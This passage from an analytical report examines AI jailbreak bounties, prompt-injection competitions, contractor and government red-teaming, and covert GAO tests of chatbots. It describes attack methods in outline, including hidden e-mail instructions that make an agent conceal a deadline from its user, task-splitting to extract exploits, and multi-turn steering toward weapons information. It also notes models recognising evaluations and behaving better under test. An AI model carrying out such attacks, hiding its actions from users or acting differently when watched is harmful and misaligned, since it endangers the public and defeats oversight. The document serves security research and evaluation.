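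If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported a perfect record for the same filters. An account ban can similarly end a tester's search early.

The filters could have been equally strong in both tests, despite the different results. If people found universal jailbreaks at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the 4,720 hours of the invited bounty would produce 1.3 on average, and none about 28% of the time. This calculation assumes that the systems, questions and people were the same in both tests, which they weren't.

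Both tests suggest that bans aren't the main reason outsiders report so few universal jailbreaks of filters like these. Even when people could earn money by attacking for weeks without losing their accounts, they found very few. The tests are less reassuring about ordinary jailbreaks that work on one or two questions. In the invited bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the detail the unrestricted model gave.

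### Changing the prize changes the count

Anthropic followed up with a bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues reported falling vulnerability rates for successive filters, based on the later rounds.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo | Test of production filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | February 2025 | February 2025 | January 2026 |
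| Hours of work | About 4,720 | About 3,700 | About 1,736 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not reported |
| Universal jailbreaks, by Anthropic's criteria | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the last two versions of the filters, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with marking schemes, for practice.

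These changes make sense if universal jailbreaks are the main worry, but they make the rounds harder to compare. After the change, someone whose attack answered six of the eight questions, just enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability, had less reason to finish and submit it. Some of the fall in the vulnerability rate could therefore come from the new payouts. But the larger top prize and the practice material would have pushed the rate up, and the study can't show which effect was stronger.

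The number of attempts is also uncertain, even though Anthropic had the logs, because some participants may have joined mainly for free access to Claude and used it for other things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted queries only from users whom the filters blocked more than 5% of the time. Without that rule, ordinary homework questions would count as failed attacks and make the filters look stronger.

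### The company bounties of 2026

Companies now pay very different amounts for different kinds of failure.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Exceptional critical security flaws | Nearly $172,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic filter bounties | Universal jailbreaks on weapons questions | $35,000 |
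| Google AI bounty | Security flaws and abuse in AI products | $30,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Reliable prompt injections, ways around bans and other abuse | $7,500 |

OpenAI's biology bounty is the closest to Anthropic's tests. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat. For the GPT-5 round that autumn, OpenAI (2025) added that the prompt had to work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without setting off the company's safety checks. A jailbreak that got the answers but alerted OpenAI wouldn't earn the full prize. The rule is sensible if monitoring is part of the defence, but it makes an unclaimed prize weak evidence of how well the model itself resists jailbreaks.

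By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had shortened the task to five questions, still for $25,000. It no longer listed the earlier $10,000 prize for a team that answered all the questions using several different prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards. In July OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

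Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and they must already have a ChatGPT account. Someone who lost their account for jailbreaking would presumably have to get it back before applying. The non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. When OpenAI announced the higher reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the previous one, how many people had tried or how long they had spent.

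OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. It runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, as SecurityWeek reported, and pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI invites reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans. If it published how many it received, outsiders could estimate much better how much a ban slows down a criminal. The bounty also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI threatened to cut off people who tried to see o1's hidden reasoning, but similar attempts could now earn a reward.

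OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works one time in five wouldn't qualify, but if a criminal e-mailed it to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail, it would hijack about 200 of the assistants.

The largest reward is for security flaws rather than jailbreaks. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had raised its security rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Anthropic made its security bounty public on 7 May 2026, according to *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (Blockchain.News, 2026). Both companies may attract many more researchers, but a researcher looking for flaws in a login page isn't testing whether the model resists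 jailbreaks.

Google has published the most about its bounty payments, but those payments show very little about jailbreaks. It started a separate AI bounty in 2025, which pays up to $30,000 for outstanding reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* lists prompt injection among the risks the programme addresses. The most likely explanation is that Google pays when an injection leads to something like stolen data, but not for the injection alone.

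The new programme paid out $350,000 in 2025, which brought Google's total for AI-related reports to $890,000. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Outsiders find plenty of problems in Google's AI products when Google invites them to look. But the programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks, so its results don't show how well Gemini resists them.

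### Injection competitions

Gray Swan runs public competitions on its website, where people attack AI agents that work with simulated tools such as e-mail, shops and medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest, which the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored. Dziemian and colleagues studied the second competition in the table.

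| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks, results published March 2026 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

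Participants broke every model in both competitions. In the 2025 challenge they made every model violate its rules in all the ways the organisers had listed. They could type attacks straight into the chat or hide them in material the agent processed, and hidden instructions worked far better. The average success rate was 27.1% for these and 5.7% for direct attacks. (These rates are per user session, so they are higher than the 3.4% per attempt.)

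The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A single try broke each model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After ten tries, most models had failed in nearly all of them.

The second competition was harder to win. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then hide it in its final answer to the user. For example, an attacker might plant text in a marketing e-mail so that the assistant marks an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the morning summary. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but Dziemian and colleagues found that participants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

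The organisers hid the models' names in both competitions, and in the second they also shuffled the false names for each participant. A tester who was afraid of one company therefore couldn't tell which models to avoid. Most models in the second competition attracted between 130 and 160 attackers each. So people avoiding Anthropic can't explain Claude's low rate, as they might in a count of published jailbreaks. The low rate is good evidence that models differ in how well they resist injection.

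Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper reporting these results, so the companies weren't neutral, but the paper shows that every one of their models failed. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are valuable because real attackers keep adapting, while a fixed list of old attacks gets easier to resist.

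Gray Swan planned to repeat the injection competition every quarter. In October 2026 it relaunched its whole arena with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is nearly twice the 2025 prize pool, so more successful attacks wouldn't by themselves mean that agents had become more vulnerable.

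These rates are hard to compare with the ones companies publish because the tests rarely match. The competition's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card both include a figure of 8.5%, but the two models aren't equally vulnerable. In the competition, 8.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including clumsy ones by beginners. In the card, it is Gray Swan's estimate of how often attackers succeed within fifteen tries, using attacks that the firm had selected.

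Even two attack success rates for one model from one competition can differ widely. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition. They had switched off extended reasoning for most of the models in the competition, so customers who leave it on may see different rates. The competition figures can't be used to check OpenAI's 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from different attacks and scenarios.

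### The NIST exercise

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the event with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets included Meta's Llama and Synthesia's avatar generator. Company representatives attended, so the researchers had little reason to fear a ban.

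The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST finished a report on the exercise but never published it. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

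These findings stayed out of the public record without anyone losing an account. In the earlier formula, the number of testers, their attempts and their success rate were all substantial, but the share of successes reported was close to zero. Anyone who counted published failures in early 2025 would have missed all 139. The public knows about them only because participants and officials talked to a journalist. So a lack of published failures isn't enough to show that bans are silencing people, since governments and employers can also keep them from publishing.

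### How to read a bounty's results

A bounty result means little unless readers know how much effort went into the testing. Anthropic published hours for its tests and query counts for most of them, so readers can use the rule of three over *n* from earlier to put a rough upper limit on the discovery rate. OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounty don't include the figures needed to do this.

Participant counts can be misleading. Anthropic's count of 339 people in its demo seems to include only those who passed the first level, because its chart shows exactly 339 people doing so. That would leave out anyone who gave up on the first question. Gray Swan reported that 161 of the nearly 2,000 participants in its 2025 competition won money. A small group of persistent people can account for most of what a competition finds.

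A programme may receive few reports because of its scope or pay, rather than because the model is hard to attack. Google's AI bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks, so it might receive no reports of them even if they were easy to find. Pay can also be too low for the work involved. A skilled researcher could spend several weeks making a prompt injection reliable and writing it up, and $7,500 may not cover that time, particularly if she isn't sure that OpenAI will accept the report. She might take paid work for a security firm instead, and the number of reports wouldn't show whether she stayed away for that reason or because she feared a ban.

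Non-disclosure agreements affect the public record much as bans do, though the company can still fix what testers report to it. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the prompts secret, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons shouldn't be on the internet. But it could publish the number of testers, hours and winners without helping attackers, as Anthropic did for its own weapons questions.

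Money can also make a model look worse than it would with unpaid testers. Anthropic offered no cash when its demo opened. It announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the first people passed all eight levels on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or kept the existing ones trying, or the task may simply have taken six days. Higher spending may not bring in many more people. Google paid out over 40% more across all its bounties in 2025 than in 2024, but to only 13% more researchers.

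Timing can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then participants had spent weeks developing attacks on other models and could try their best ones on o3 immediately. The rates for models included from the start also counted participants' weak early attempts, which lowered them.

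With the same effort, a criminal would usually find it harder to succeed than participants in bounties and competitions do, though a criminal may put in far more effort. Participants in Anthropic's demo learned from a grader when an answer was good enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Attackers in the injection competition could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that someone who plants text on a web page usually lacks.

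### What an unclaimed reward implies about cost

An unclaimed reward can indicate how long a successful attack takes. If a tester values her time at *w* dollars an hour and a success takes *h* hours on average, she should try for a reward *R* only if *R* is greater than *w* × *h*. If plenty of capable people know about the reward and nobody wins it, *h* is probably greater than *R*/*w*. For a $50,000 reward and a tester who values her time at $100 an hour, *R*/*w* is 500 hours.

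How much effort an unclaimed prize implies depends heavily on what testers' time is worth to them. Anthropic's invited bounty paid about $20 for each hour that participants worked, and the demo paid about $15. At $20 an hour, an unclaimed $50,000 prize would imply 2,500 hours of work. The top ten participants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. People who compete for fame or a job will work longer than the prize money alone would justify, so their failure is stronger evidence that the model is hard to break.

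These are average hours across everyone who tries, including those who find nothing. The tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production filters spent 30 hours on it, or $3,000 of work at $100 an hour. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours, worth roughly $174,000. Both are reasonable estimates of what the attack cost. A criminal as skilled as that tester might need only 30 hours, while one who had to hire people without knowing who would succeed should expect to pay for closer to 1,736.

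If only the first winner gets paid, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, a reward may go unclaimed even though the attack is affordable. Suppose ten equally good testers compete for $50,000. Each can expect $5,000 on average, which pays for 50 hours of work at $100 an hour. None of them would find an attack that takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, even though they put in 500 hours in total. A criminal with no rivals could find it for $10,000 at the same hourly rate.

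A bounty also has to reward the kind of attack an attacker would want. OpenAI asks for one prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a clean chat. An attacker can use a different trick for each question and spread the work over several days, so an unclaimed prize for that one prompt doesn't show how much an adequate attack would cost. A claimed prize is easier to interpret. The team that won $20,000 in Anthropic's demo showed that a universal jailbreak of that system was worth attempting for about that much money, plus whatever the publicity was worth to them.

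The longer a bounty goes unclaimed against the same system, the stronger the evidence that the system is hard to break. But companies replace their models quickly. If the bounty moves to each new model, that evidence has to build up again, although testers can reuse what they learned from the old model.

All of this assumes that outsiders would hear about a winner. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement prevents winners from announcing that they won, and OpenAI doesn't have to disclose it either. The increase from $25,000 to $50,000 might mean nobody could win the smaller prize, or that someone did and OpenAI wanted to attract more people like them.

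## Controlled tests in which bans play no part

A bounty's findings depend on who the money attracts. Company staff, contractors, and government institutes with agreed access also attack AI models, as part of their job. None of them risks losing an account for it, and neither does a researcher who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it on her own computer. If the leading models seemed robust only because companies had driven testers away, people who can test without that risk should break them easily.

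### Contractors and automated attackers

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos, which is for vetted organisations, has looser ones. The current pair came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes in fair detail who attacked the model and how.

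Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to get working exploits for publicly documented software flaws but never got one from Fable alone. They also found no universal jailbreak. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained partly on techniques from its public competitions, to make 100 harmful requests in chat and 100 that could serve good or bad ends. It got useful information on only two, both from the second group.

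Bans are unlikely to explain these results, since Anthropic was paying the firms to break the model. But 74 hours isn't very long. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour. If it takes 25 hours to find on average, they will find it within 74 hours about 95% of the time. If it takes 100 hours on average, which is how long one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's weapons filters took, they will miss it nearly half the time.

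Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's rules allowed one of them outright. In the other ten, the testers split a job into requests that were each permitted, without telling Fable what the whole job was. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit, and in the remaining four the testers got one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic doesn't count any of the 11 as a jailbreak, and it expects that weaker models could have done similar work unaided. A stricter judge might count the four exploits as failures. Monitoring an account over time might also catch this kind of attack, but the contractors' results don't seem to include such monitoring.

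Anthropic also runs an automated attacker, an AI model without safety training. It gets 400 calls to the protected model, gets a notice when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An attack counts as successful only if an automatic check confirms that it worked. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had changed some of the tasks but reran the older models on the new set, so the comparison is fairer than one between two published cards. An ordinary customer who behaved like this would probably have their account reviewed long before the 400th call.

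The tests vary a great deal in how hard they are to pass.

| Test | Tries | Did the attacks adapt? | Safeguards on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1, cyber | Over 6,500 requests | Yes | Fable's production safeguards | No exploit from Fable alone |
| Gray Swan on Fable 5.1, chat | 200 harmful or dual-use queries | Yes | Fable's production safeguards | Useful information on 2 queries |
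| Anthropic's automated attacker on Fable 5.1, cyber | 400 calls | Yes | Fable's production safeguards | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's harmful requests, API | Single requests | No | None beyond the model's training | 5.3% unsafe answers |
| Anthropic's harmful requests, claude.ai | Single requests | No | System prompt only | 0.5% unsafe answers |
| Gray Swan on GPT-6 Astra, injection | 15 per scenario | No, selected earlier attacks | Version with safeguards | 8.5% success within 15 tries |

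The harmful requests in the fourth and fifth rows cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. They are undisguised, so they measure ordinary refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers more often than Fable 5 (5.3% against 3.1%), while on claude.ai both did so about 0.5% of the time. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and it traced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs. The system prompt alone cut unsafe answers by a factor of about 11, so two outsiders who tested the same model through different products could publish very different rates even if neither had received a warning.

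### Fixed attacks make new models look good

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement.

Some of an improvement like this can come from how a company chooses its attacks. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used AI attackers that it had instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models were therefore bound to do badly. Suppose two models each fall to 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, but only 40 attacks work on both. A tester who uses only the 100 attacks that broke the older model will measure a success rate of 100% against that model and 40% against the newer one, which makes the newer model look much stronger even though the two are equally robust.

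OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so Astra couldn't pass just by having learned that attacker's habits. The fixed tests are still biased toward attacks that worked on older models. A second test helps more, because its attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. Astra also beat its predecessors on that test, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

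The best-known evidence on fixed attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They designed attacks for each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The defences had looked strong because the original evaluators, whom nobody had banned, used attacks that didn't adapt. Most of the 12 were research prototypes or single filters, though, so the same attackers might do considerably worse against all the layers of defence around Fable or Astra.

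Small differences in how an attack is written can greatly change how often it succeeds. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the programmer Willison describes experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on how models confuse text from different sources. When the researchers made changes to the style of their attacks that a human reader would barely notice, average success fell from 61% to 10%. An evaluator who happened to use only the less effective style would report about one-sixth the success rate, and someone who was free to experiment would discover the mistake. Bans make such experiments harder, but companies that test only against old lists of attacks can get the same misleadingly low rate without banning anyone.

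Success rates from adaptive tests are also hard to interpret without a clear denominator. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive injection attacks on coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeed, and each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 tries will succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios, the attacker will succeed in about one in 240. Either way, the rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, and bans can't explain the drop because the attacks were part of Anthropic's evaluation. There is similar evidence from Gray Swan's separate benchmark, on which Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the lowest injection rate yet seen.

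### Government institutes with agreed access

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, get access to companies' internal systems as well as protection from bans. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave both governments access to its filters and to Claude at several stages of development.

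They found serious problems, including a universal jailbreak of Claude that could evade standard detection. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching them. CAISI, working with OpenAI, found two security flaws in the company's agent. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time.

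The institutes had inside information that ordinary testers don't get, even with accounts exempt from enforcement. Their results therefore don't show that outsiders would have found the same failures if companies had let them test freely. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

The institutes are more useful for showing change over time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. Bans can't have caused the increase, because the institute was not at risk of suspension. This is some of the best evidence that leading models have become harder to break, although it covers only two models in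 one subject area. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, described the same trend to CyberScoop, saying that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. One person's impression is weak evidence. He would presumably also find jailbreaking harder if a company had quietly moved his account to a stricter model, a problem the institute's measurements don't have.

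Private testers can also have agreed access. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. It tested an early version without the outer biological filters. That version refused only 2.1% of requests about evading screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then helped, which could still have taught someone the method. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November.

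SecureBio chose its own methods and published the result on 2 December, so the public learned of the failure about two weeks after the release. The production filters were hiding the weakness, so an outsider with an ordinary account would probably have seen no sign of it, even without any bans. The weakness still mattered because, as SecureBio points out, attackers may get past the filters, and companies switch them off for some trusted customers.

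Even testers who can't lose their accounts may get misleadingly good results if the model recognises a test and behaves better than it would for a customer. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise evaluations all the time unless OpenAI changes its approach. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could prevent dangerous abilities from being detected before release. Nobody has shown how much recognising a test lowers jailbreak rates. Real attackers' requests may look much like a red team's, in which case the model would be cautious with both.

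### Cisco's test of 15 models

Company and institute tests mostly cover one developer's models at a time, but in 2026 the network equipment company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

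Both the range and the method count against the idea that low rates mostly reflect testers' fear of bans. A single team tested all the models, so the elevenfold difference between the best and worst can't have come from one company scaring off more people than another. Five-turn conversations would also have given a company that bans people for repeated attempts little time to intervene in any one of them, though testing 15 models presumably took many conversations.

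The Next Web doesn't mention what kind of accounts Cisco used. If they were ordinary accounts, Cisco found plenty of failures despite enforcement. If the companies had agreed not to suspend them, the test belongs with the institutes' tests. A company may also have flagged Cisco's accounts partway through and given them a more cautious model, which would make the rates too low. Anyone using the 8% as a measure of robustness needs to know which of these happened.

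The rates also look high beside SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused every request on its task. The two results are compatible because Cisco steered conversations gradually, while SecureBio measured whether the model would refuse a fixed set of requests. Cisco also tested older models and may have counted answers that wouldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, concluded that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. That is probably true, but a criminal gains much more from a model that fails 88% of the time than from one that fails 8%.

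### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models seem to offer a natural comparison. Their developers can't suspend anyone who runs them privately, so testers should be able to find any of their failures. If closed models had equally good defences but far fewer known failures, bans would be an obvious possible explanation.

In practice, models' defences differ. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak. The most secure one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for a group of American models. Neither side was likely to ban CAISI, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and CAISI works with the leading American companies. Most of the twelvefold gap must therefore come from the models and their safeguards.

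It isn't clear how much comes from each. A company that hosts a model can add filters, but someone who downloads a model can run it without any. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how large the effect of filters can be. If OpenAI had released that version's weights, testers would have found a very weak model, and people might have attributed the contrast with ChatGPT to OpenAI's bans.

DeepSeek and OpenAI also have different budgets and customers, operate under different laws, and may train their models to refuse different things. The best test would compare an open model and a closed model that one company released at about the same time, with the closed model's filters off. OpenAI has released open-weight models, so it could run this test itself.

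Testers also treat open models differently. They can examine an open model's internal calculations and use them to design attacks, which they can't do through ChatGPT, so they may find more failures for the same effort. But a person with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which removes the need for a jailbreak. A very weak open model could therefore have few published jailbreaks.

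CAISI's test gives a rough idea of how much weaker some open models were than closed ones in 2025 when bans played no part. Comparing that gap with the one outsiders find would tell us more than comparing two models. If outsiders found 12 times as many failures per hour of work in the same open models as in the same closed ones, the two gaps would match, leaving no difference to attribute to bans. If they found 50 times as many, something else would have to be reducing the number found in closed models, and enforcement would be one possible cause. This comparison is hard to make because people who publish jailbreaks rarely record their hours.

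### The dispute over Amazon's finding

People who agree on what a tester found can still disagree about whether it was a serious failure. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. The Wall Street Journal identified them as the source of the alleged jailbreak behind the US export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Amazon has not confirmed that it did the testing. It said that governments often ask its advice on security risks, but that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

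Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. According to Willison, the researchers had given Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned its work into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, since programmers need to test their repairs. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had reported no new flaws in real software.

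Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Officials evidently took it more seriously. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, these centred on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders use these programs to understand flaws, but attackers can build on them. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

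The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. But Anthropic chose to show the report to Moussouris, who said she wasn't being paid, and neither Amazon nor the government has made a detailed case in public. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak of its model would rate as merely informational on a draft severity scale that Anthropic wrote itself.

Pliny had published a different jailbreak of Fable 5 the same week. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* blames that jailbreak for the shutdown, whereas the Journal's reporting points to Amazon. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's complaint that some outputs hadn't come from Fable at all, but this complaint concerned examples a researcher had shared publicly, not Amazon's report. Anyone counting known failures of Fable 5 could easily treat the two cases as one or attribute the consequences of one to the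 other.

By 1 July Anthropic had brought both models back. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate covers one known technique and has the usual weakness of tests that use fixed attacks. Two months later Anthropic changed what it was trying to block. Its safeguards for Fable 5.1 allow every user to look for flaws in source code, and Anthropic also permits some inputs that demonstrate those flaws. Much of what Amazon reportedly got Fable 5 to do would therefore no longer count as a jailbreak. Recorded failures could then fall even if the model resisted attack no better than before and no tester had lost an account.

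The shutdown had the same effect as banning every outside tester at once. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks and tests new models against them, had found 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. It had found 11 that worked on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew the model. The drop probably reflects real progress, since 0DIN was drawing on known attacks each time, but 0DIN treats the 11 as a minimum because it never finished the test.

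## Covert tests and misuse records from ordinary accounts

Contractors and government institutes attack models with the company's agreement, so their results can't show how soon the company would have stopped an ordinary customer. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, posed as ordinary customers of four AI companies without telling them. It published the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

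Nothing protected the GAO investigators' accounts from enforcement, but the investigators could lose only accounts they had opened for the test, so fear of a ban can't have held the testing back much. If enforcement reduced what GAO found, it must have done so by cutting a test short.

### Four platforms and two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercially available AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified the platforms only by letter, so readers can't tell which one gave which answers.

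Random assignment kept the investigators from giving the harder task to a platform they expected to do badly. But with only two platforms per scenario, it couldn't balance out differences between the platforms.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full report, the investigators opened individual subscriber accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began on free plans and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Published prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators succeeded only after they began adapting to each system's answers. An evaluator who had stopped at the published prompts would have wrongly reported that all four platforms were robust. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of research defences.

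Under GAO's stopping rule, a test ended once the platform had produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without it. Every platform produced such information in less than 12 hours, although GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Brinsa explains that GAO called information viable if someone who had it could probably carry out the resulting plan. To check this, investigators visited sites and consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They didn't build or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the visits also turned up errors, including roads in the wrong place.

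The platforms put together existing information within hours instead of weeks or months, according to GAO's summary page. This speedup is the kind of uplift Clymer and colleagues try to measure in their safety case. Measuring it properly would require a second team to do the same task with only a search engine.

### The one suspension came too late

Well before these tests, a commercial developer told GAO that it restricts people who violate its policies from using its model further. The covert tests give some idea of how quickly four companies restrict such users.

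GAO's results table lists "yes" for all four platforms in the row on whether they denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. Brinsa separates these responses by time, whereas the row alone could give the impression that suspensions interrupted the tests.

| What happened | Platforms, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards reacted in some way | 4 |
| GAO obtained information it judged viable | 4 |
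| The company suspended the account before the test ended | 0 |
| The company suspended the account after the test ended | 1 |
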